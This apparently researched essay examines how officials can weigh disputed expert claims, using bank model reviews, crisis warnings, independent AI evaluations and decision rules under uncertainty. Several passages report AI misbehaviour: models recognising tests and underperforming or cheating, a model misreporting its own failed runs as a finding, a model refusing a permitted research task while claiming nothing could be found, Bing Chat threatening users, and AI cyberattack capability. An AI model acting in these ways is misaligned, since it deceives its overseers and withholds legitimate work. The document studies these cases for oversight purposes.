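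Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate how much they could lose. A trader whose bonus depends on a model has a reason not to look for its faults. In 2011 the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on this problem. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) summarizes its central idea, effective challenge, as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limits and bring about changes. It depends on three things:

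- incentives, since the people who check a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes
- competence, since they must understand how it works
- influence, since the bank must act on what they find

The checkers examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor whether the bank is using it as intended, and compare its predictions with what happened. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was to review each model at least once a year. If data were too scarce for a proper check, the bank had to tell senior managers and might limit the model's use.

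JPMorgan's model reviewers were separate from its traders but did not have enough influence to make them wait. The bank's investment office wanted a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. They approved the model in January 2012, and the office's reported risk fell by about half. The bank later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look safer than it was. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion.

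In April 2026 the supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and says the people doing it need expertise, independence and standing in the organization. But it drops the annual review. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act if it manages its models unsafely. The new text also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these systems are new and changing quickly.

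In November the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for examiners that does cover them. Following an executive order, the OCC calls all AI "super intelligence", including ordinary chatbots. Independent challenge is one of the framework's 16 components, but the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The supervisors have weakened their best-known rule for challenging models just as banks adopt models that are harder to check. There is a case for flexibility, though, since an annual review makes little sense for a system that its supplier updates every few weeks.

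### Rajan's warning in 2005

The most famous warning before the 2008 financial crisis came from inside the establishment. In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for a conference that celebrated Greenspan's career. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented a paper called *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*

Rajan argued that the way investors paid fund managers encouraged hidden risks. A manager can beat rivals for years by taking a risk that earns a little almost every year and very occasionally loses a fortune. Suppose a trade earns an extra 1% in 49 years out of 50 and loses 60% in the other. Its average return is

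0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22% a year.

Yet the chance of five good years in a row is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so about nine in ten managers who make this losing bet will look skilled. Managers also have a reason to copy one another, because nobody gets fired for losing money when everyone else does. A bad year would then hurt many firms at once. Rajan warned that banks might stop lending to each other because they could not tell which of them was in trouble, as happened in 2007 and 2008.

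Most of those who spoke in response disagreed with Rajan. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied that new financial products had spread risk more widely and made the system more resilient. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided and compared finance to air travel, which had made people better off despite occasional crashes. Blinder was one of the few who defended Rajan. Jackson Hole is a conference, and nobody there had a duty to investigate whether Rajan was right.

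The IMF, Rajan's own employer, did not take up his warning either. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office blamed the Fund's failure to foresee the crisis partly on groupthink and on a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have one. Some senior staff thought that expressing strongly contrarian views could ruin a career. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found a similar problem in banks. In 2006 Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, discovered that about 60% of the mortgages the bank was buying from other lenders did not meet its standards. He had the incentives and competence to challenge the purchases, but not the influence to stop them. He warned his superiors repeatedly, but the bank kept buying.

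Recorded votes did not help the Fed either. In August 2008 the only dissenter on the FOMC, Richard Fisher, wanted a higher interest rate. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee voted unanimously to keep the rate unchanged, and three weeks later it made an emergency cut. A vote can reveal only disagreement among those voting, and few members saw how bad the crisis would become.

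### The warnings that proved wrong

An inquiry that looks for people who predicted a disaster will nearly always find some. In 2009 the economist Dirk Bezemer listed a dozen people who had foreseen the housing crash, but nobody seems to have counted the false warnings from the same years. Without that number, an official can't tell how much attention a typical warning deserved.

Some of the failed warnings came from very good economists. In early 2005 Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser warned that foreign lenders might soon stop financing America's trade deficit, causing a hard landing in 2005 or 2006. The dollar rose in 2005, and when a crisis came, investors bought dollars because they considered them safe. Roubini became famous for a different warning, made in 2006, about the housing market. In 2010, 23 economists, investors and commentators wrote an open letter warning that the Fed's bond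 purchases risked inflation. Inflation then stayed below the Fed's 2% target for most of the decade.

Rajan warned only of "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", so the crash does not prove that his critics should have expected one. His paper deserved serious investigation because it described a mechanism that regulators could check. They could have asked banks how they paid their traders and how much they would lose if many borrowers defaulted together. Officials can likewise give priority to warnings about AI that describe a process they can look for now.

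### What transfers to AI advice

An outside member of the MPC casts about 24 votes in a three-year term, and new inflation figures arrive every month. That is enough to see whether the member tends to be too worried or too relaxed about inflation. Scientists who advise on the risk of an AI takeover might vote only once, on a question with no precedent, and might never learn whether they were right.

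Central bankers also share a goal. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, so members of the MPC mostly disagree about how to reach it. Advisers on AI may agree about a danger and still vote differently because one cares more about open research and another about preventing disasters. Their votes would be easier to interpret if the advisers voted on a factual question, such as whether a new model could keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. They could vote separately on what to do about it.

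Mistakes are also easier to correct in monetary policy. A committee that raises rates by a quarter of a point too much can reverse the increase six weeks later, although some people may have lost their jobs by then. A company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone may have copied them.

The closest match would be a vote on a question that AI advisers face often, such as the risk from each new frontier model. Each member of a panel could give a probability that the model will cause a specified kind of incident within a year. After 20 or 30 releases, officials would have some evidence of how well each member predicts common failures, but less of how well they predict rare disasters. The European Union's panel could write this into its own voting rules, but its members depend on the European Commission for reappointment,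 so they would have less protection than a Fed governor if their published votes displeased the Commission.

Effective challenge depends less on a long track record, because a skilled reviewer can find a bad test or a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong. An AI company could let that reviewer delay a release, a power that JPMorgan's reviewers lacked in practice. At OpenAI, METR could not set the scope of its investigation.

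## Testing the claim instead of weighing the scientists

Votes, reviews and forecasts all start from what experts believe. When experts disagree about what an AI system can do today, an official can sometimes have someone test the system instead. Independent evaluation, in which a body other than the developer tests an AI model, can settle some capability claims almost completely and others hardly at all.

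### How a dispute becomes a test

Suppose one scientist tells a minister that AI can break into a company's network on its own, and another calls that hype. To test the claim, someone first has to turn it into a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this by building "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. The tester then needs access to the model. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026.

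A score also means little without a human baseline. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise. Timing people is slower and more expensive than estimating, but it gives a more reliable baseline.

Next, the tester runs the model several times and grades the results. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done this. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can take over the network, but too few to measure its success rate, which could lie anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

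Finally, the tester publishes the result and its limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The minister's two scientists now have a narrower question to argue about, which AISI plans to test in simulations with active defenses.

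METR combines results from many tasks into one number, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In a simplified version of METR's curve, a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t with probability

1 / (1 + t/h).

A model has a one-hour horizon if it completes half of the tasks that take an hour. Such a model might also complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. From these same results, an enthusiast can say that it does an hour's work, and a skeptic can say that it is reliable only for tasks of up to 15 minutes.

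### Who runs the tests and on whose terms

| Body | What it is | How it gets access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Part of the UK government | By agreement, often before release |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | By agreement, unless the model's weights are public |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission | By law, under the EU's AI Act |
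| METR | Non-profit | By agreement, on terms that vary |
| Epoch AI | Independent research group | Mostly tests models that anyone can use |

Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023. Both institutes have kept testing models through a change of ruling party, though in 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names. Neither government gave its institute the power to force a company to hand over a model. The American institute, now called CAISI, instead signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test their major new models before and after release.

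The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without an agreement with the company. In September 2025 CAISI found that they trailed American models in performance and security. The US government was glad to announce this result, so it would be useful for another country's institute to repeat the tests.

A developer that grants evaluators access can also decide what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether it applied to each cut. METR had at least secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the report's findings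 depended on them. A government that negotiates access should insist on the same right.

### Proofs and attacks that anyone can check

A mathematical proof written for Lean, the proof checker that Levent Alpöge used for the Riemann hypothesis, requires almost no trust in whoever produced it. Anyone who has the files can run the check again. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file matches the famous problem, so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

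OpenAI's AI has proved another famous result, on the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical basis for the physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, while the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. Physicists will want those pages to learn why the theorem is true, but an official who only wants to know whether AI can prove such theorems doesn't need them. However, a correct proof doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve, which was Gary Marcus's complaint about OpenAI's October results.

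An attack on a code is almost as easy to check if the attack runs on an ordinary computer. The tester picks a secret key at random and sees whether the attack finds it. This test made Anthropic confident in its attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an official American standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that also houses CAISI.

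According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians already knew that a certain hidden symmetry in a lattice would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one rejected it too early while the other made it work. The researcher supervising them was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management.

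For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to find a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break. But the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK's small size was much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so they had weeks to study it before the company published on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn. Nobody had to decide whether to trust Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing off its model.

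The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. That attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, far too many for anyone to run it. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was right. If AI produces more claims of this kind, governments may have to wait for experts to check them.

Anthropic chose which attacks to publish, so the HAWK result alone can't show how often the model succeeds. CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark Anthropic built with several universities, is a better measure of this. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the benchmark's easier group, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in its harder group.

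### Tests of ordinary work

Most work can't be checked against a Lean file or a secret key, so people have to judge whether the result is good enough. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

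An employee who met 65% of the requirements would have to redo the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Still, Hong and colleagues had to drop one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

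The follow-up in November tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

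The index can hide such differences because it is a kind of average. For the previous pair of models, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A ministry that used the overall score to choose a model for writing software would have bought the one that scored lower on software.

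Epoch's own ranking also depends on the tasks it uses. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Officials should therefore test models on the work the government wants done.

Tests on real work can also show fast progress from a low start. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, and human graders compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Decoder reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects at launch and 16.1% eight months later. These results can support a skeptic, because the best agent still failed on about five projects in six, or an enthusiast, because the success rate had grown more than sixfold.

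### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The dispute between Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan depends partly on whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Companies have the best data on this, but their statements are hard to reconcile. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

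Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 29 November 2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole process, if people spend the time they save checking its output. Google also had a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, out by late November, so something may have changed in the weeks between the statements. A company may also want to sound careful in risk reports and impressive in interviews. The October statement deserves more weight because it included measurements, and an official should ask Google to publish the same measurements again.

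METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR also estimates that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, but adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic may be ahead of Google in this respect, or the two may have measured different things.

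In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Naam puts the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. For the same models, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer. But this compares messy real requests with tidy benchmark tasks. If more than a fifth of real requests fail because the instructions are unclear or the data are missing, no model, however capable, can reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

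An experiment could avoid some of these problems. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

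times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. But random assignment removes the worry that better researchers simply chose the better model, and a government could pay for a larger version without seeing any company's secrets.

### From a test result to an official decision

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people disagreed about whether it was dangerous or merely well marketed. Governments still agreed that they needed independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI was well placed to provide it because it had been tracking models' hacking skills since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones. Its report gave officials firmer evidence than testimony. The report also included official advice, based on the test, that organizations should install security updates, restrict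 access and keep detailed logs, but they were not required to follow it.

In 2026, the United States ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The website Tech Jack Solutions found several press reports that the government was worried about jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules, but cautioned that it had not seen the directive. *Fable is Back*, an episode of the podcast The AI Daily Brief, describes how one of the models, Fable 5, returned with new safeguards after the government lifted the controls. Without the text of the directive, it is impossible to say whether the government relied on an outside test, the company's own results or something else.

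A clearer case comes from the car industry. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for a small non-profit, measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed, although it had passed the official laboratory test. The university published the results in May 2014. California's air regulator repeated the measurements and rejected Volkswagen's explanations. Together with the EPA, it threatened to withhold approval of the company's 2016 models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions only during it.

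The engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car. The law already set a limit, so the regulators did not have to decide what the number meant, and they could block the sale of new models. AISI had no legal limit to compare its results with and no power to stop a release, and California's SB 53 provides neither.

### What a test can miss

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognize a test, but an AI model may learn to do so by itself. Evaluators look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also found many instances of cheating. This method works only while people can read the reasoning, and Marius Hobbhahn told the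 Senate that they no longer always can. One remedy is to measure models in everyday use as well as in the laboratory, as the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road did.

Even an honest model can fail a test it could have passed. When an Anthropic researcher first asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, it refused to try and insisted there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then reorganized its search and found a new attack several days later. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

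Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it will fail ten times in a row with probability

(1 − p)¹⁰,

which is still 5% when p is 26%. A hacker who can afford a hundred attempts would find such a model very useful. AISI also found that Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to the largest computing budget it allowed. In April the model could not finish AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower". Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later. Tests are therefore much better at proving that AI can do something than at proving that it can't, which puts skeptics such as Yann LeCun at a disadvantage even when they are right.

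AISI needs harder simulations now that AI has solved both of the existing ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows how quickly AISI's estimates went out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months, and by May the newest models had exceeded that rate too.

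Harder tests are also harder to write correctly. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark (as quoted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, so officials who had relied on the ranking were misled less than those who had relied on the scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of the other benchmarks Epoch reviewed that autumn, one passed, three were flawed and four had too little published information to judge.

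METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which show fast improvement and obvious gaps. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures, since he and Narayanan expect judgment to be harder to automate than coding.

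Christiano could also accept all of these results. He and Narayanan disagree about how soon such gaps will close, and no evaluator can test that on models that don't exist yet.

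## Choosing a policy while experts still disagree

Officials face the evidence dilemma because they have to make rules for models that companies have not built yet, and no test can show what those models will do. If they act early, they may adopt a rule that does not work and is hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

Several laws show the risk of acting early. They apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Waiting is also risky. Companies keep much of the evidence private, so it may not emerge on its own, and the best models improve from month to month while a major law usually takes years.

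### How much evidence is enough

Fei-Fei Li, Rishi Bommasani and others who call for evidence-based policy argue that the evidence required for a law should depend on how much it commits a government to. A ban on releasing certain models has downsides whether or not the danger exists, so they want a legislature to have credible evidence that AI adds to a danger and that the ban would reduce it before passing one. In the meantime, they want governments to encourage testing before release and track harm afterward, in addition to the disclosure and protection for outside testers that California's working group recommended.

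Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

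Casper and colleagues also cite a cancer doctor who urged Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco industry used such arguments to delay regulation for years. This shows how people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that Li or Bommasani is doing so. The comparison would be closer if AI companies were hiding proof of serious danger, as tobacco companies did, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they are.

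Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, written shutdown procedures and incident reports.

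Opponents of process rules fear that the resulting reports will later be used to justify bans. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer for the public, but a company that expects embarrassing results still has a reason to resist.

The two sides now recommend many of the same measures, but they still disagree about substantive rules, especially where convincing evidence might come too late to help.

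### Whether a guess can justify a law

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment backed by a good track record, but they think no track record can show skill at judging very rare events.

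They support this last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Nobody has a thousand resolved questions about AI catastrophes, so their conclusion still holds for AI, but skill at judging rare events is easier to measure than they suggest.

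Their political argument, which does not depend on this arithmetic, is that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and telling them that experts guessed 10% is a poor explanation.

Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also thinks that forecasters can estimate the risk in parts: whether anyone will build AI more capable than people, whether it will pursue the wrong goals, and whether it will then wipe people out. Each part has some precedent, such as the species that humans have driven to extinction.

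Splitting the question shows where people disagree, but it doesn't necessarily bring their answers closer. Multiplying the three parts gives a total risk of 0.075% for someone who puts them at 30%, 5% and 5%, and 22.5% for someone who puts them at 90%, 50% and 50%. Tokson also writes that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a majority gave that answer for only one wording of the question.

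Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but a reader commented that they can hardly know this if the risk is so uncertain. An official who rejects a safety measure is also acting on an estimate, even if nobody writes it down.

### A break-even price for safety

Suppose a measure costs C and would remove a fraction r of a loss L. If the loss has probability p, the measure pays on average when

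p > C / (r × L).

If a disaster would cost $1,000 billion and a $1 billion measure would remove a tenth of the loss, the measure breaks even when the probability of the disaster is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. In the eight-week study of disagreement about AI risk, the median skeptic's final estimate was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's was 20%. Those estimates were for something far worse than a $1,000 billion disaster, but if they applied to this disaster too, the skeptic would reject the measure and the concerned participant would accept it.

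If the measure cost only $100 million, the break-even probability would be 0.1%, and both would accept it. The skeptic should be willing to pay up to $120 million for a measure this effective, and the concerned participant up to $20 billion, so they can agree on anything cheaper than $120 million without settling their dispute. But the agreement would be fragile, because skeptics' estimates vary. The median skeptic started the study at 0.10%, exactly the break-even point, and the least worried skeptic ended at 0.0001% and should pay no more than $100,000.

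This helps explain why disclosure and incident reporting attract support from both camps. They impose little burden compared with a ban, and they are useful even if the worst never happens, since an incident report can also help prevent fraud or ordinary hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In a joint statement in Asterisk, they and Daniel Kokotajlo's group back such measures, along with legal protection for independent safety researchers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

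A reporting rule can be worth its cost even if it doesn't directly prevent any harm. Suppose an official puts the chance of the $1,000 billion disaster at 0.5% and therefore rejects the $1 billion measure. A reporting rule would cost $100 million. There is a 10% chance that the reports will raise the official's estimate to 4%, and a 90% chance that they will lower it to about 0.1%. At 4%, the $1 billion measure would prevent an average loss of $4 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $300 million, three times the cost of the reporting rule. But if the measure would be only half as effective by the time the reports arrived, the net gain would be $1 billion, and the reporting rule would break even.

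### Where the calculation breaks down

People often disagree about C, the cost of a measure. Supporters of California's SB 1047 mostly expected it to add paperwork, while Li also feared it would damage open research. If a measure costs $50 billion instead of $1 billion, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 50%. An average also hides who is harmed, such as a university laboratory that loses access to open models and may not feel compensated by a small benefit to everyone else.

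They also disagree about r. If incident reports would remove 1% of the loss instead of 10%, even the $100 million version is justified only if the probability of disaster is above 1%, so the skeptic would no longer support it. The right value of r depends partly on why AI misbehaves. Better containment would prevent a lot of harm if Yann LeCun is right about the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, but much less if Yoshua Bengio is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting development increases the danger, r is negative for a restriction, and a higher chance of disaster makes it less attractive.

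Another problem is that a large enough loss, L, can justify almost any measure. If the loss is a thousand times larger, the break-even probability for the $1 billion measure falls from 1% to 0.001%, and even the skeptic should accept the measure. If the loss is infinite, every measure that helps at all is worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. An official can reduce this problem by stating the loss in advance and comparing the measure with other ways of spending the same money on safety.

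Finally, the formula assumes that officials decide only once. They can often wait and decide later, which has value if the other choice is permanent. Delaying the publication of a model's weights, for example, keeps both choices open. Opponents of a pause also worry about permanent effects, because they fear that America would never regain a lead it lost to China.

### Deciding without an agreed probability

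Officials can also compare policies across several scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a guide for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is powerful but normal, and that it may lead to superintelligence. It recommends looking for policies that work reasonably well under all three, such as testing systems under realistic conditions and preparing for failures.

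When no policy does well in every scenario, officials need a rule for choosing one. Tokson favors maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Another rule, minimax regret, defines a policy's regret in each scenario as how much worse it would do than the best policy for that scenario. Officials then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The two rules can give opposite answers. In the example below, an uncontrolled disaster costs $1,000 billion. Incident reports cost $0.1 billion and remove 10% of that loss, while a long pause in AI development costs $700 billion and removes 90%.

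| Policy | Total cost if the danger is real | Total cost if it is not | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Require incident reports | 900.1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| Pause development | 800 | 700 | 700 |

Under maximin, officials would choose the pause because its worst-case cost, 800, is the lowest. Compared with incident reports, the pause saves only about 100 if the danger is real and costs about 700 more if it is not. Its average cost would be lower than that of incident reports only if the disaster were more than about 87% likely. Under minimax regret, officials would choose the incident reports.

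*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) says one reason infrastructure planners like minimax regret is that it gives weight to the scenarios in which their choice makes a real difference. Climate economists use it too, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) calls the maximin approach often too conservative. But minimax regret does not always favor the moderate option. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to 100 versions of the models that economists use for climate policy and finds that it leads to faster emissions cuts. In the AI example, officials following this rule would choose the pause if it cost 200 instead of 700.

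The weak point of both rules is that they depend on which scenarios officials list. If officials leave out the dangerous one, doing nothing looks best, but if they include every disaster anyone can imagine, they may prepare for absurd ones. LeCun and Bengio would probably disagree about the list as much as about the probabilities.

### Asking experts what they don't know

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wants experts to keep giving probabilities, but also to say how much evidence they have for and against a catastrophe. He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you can be sure of only one star, so your "Belief" is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility"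 is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

For AI, Lohn divides an expert's judgment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Here C is the Belief, and 1 − N is the Plausibility. The matching probability is

C / (C + N).

An expert who says 25% might therefore mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance. Another might mean C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which also gives 25% but leaves 0.996 as ignorance. The first expert claims to understand the risk well, while the second claims to know almost nothing about it. A minister might reasonably act on the first answer but pay for more research after hearing the second.

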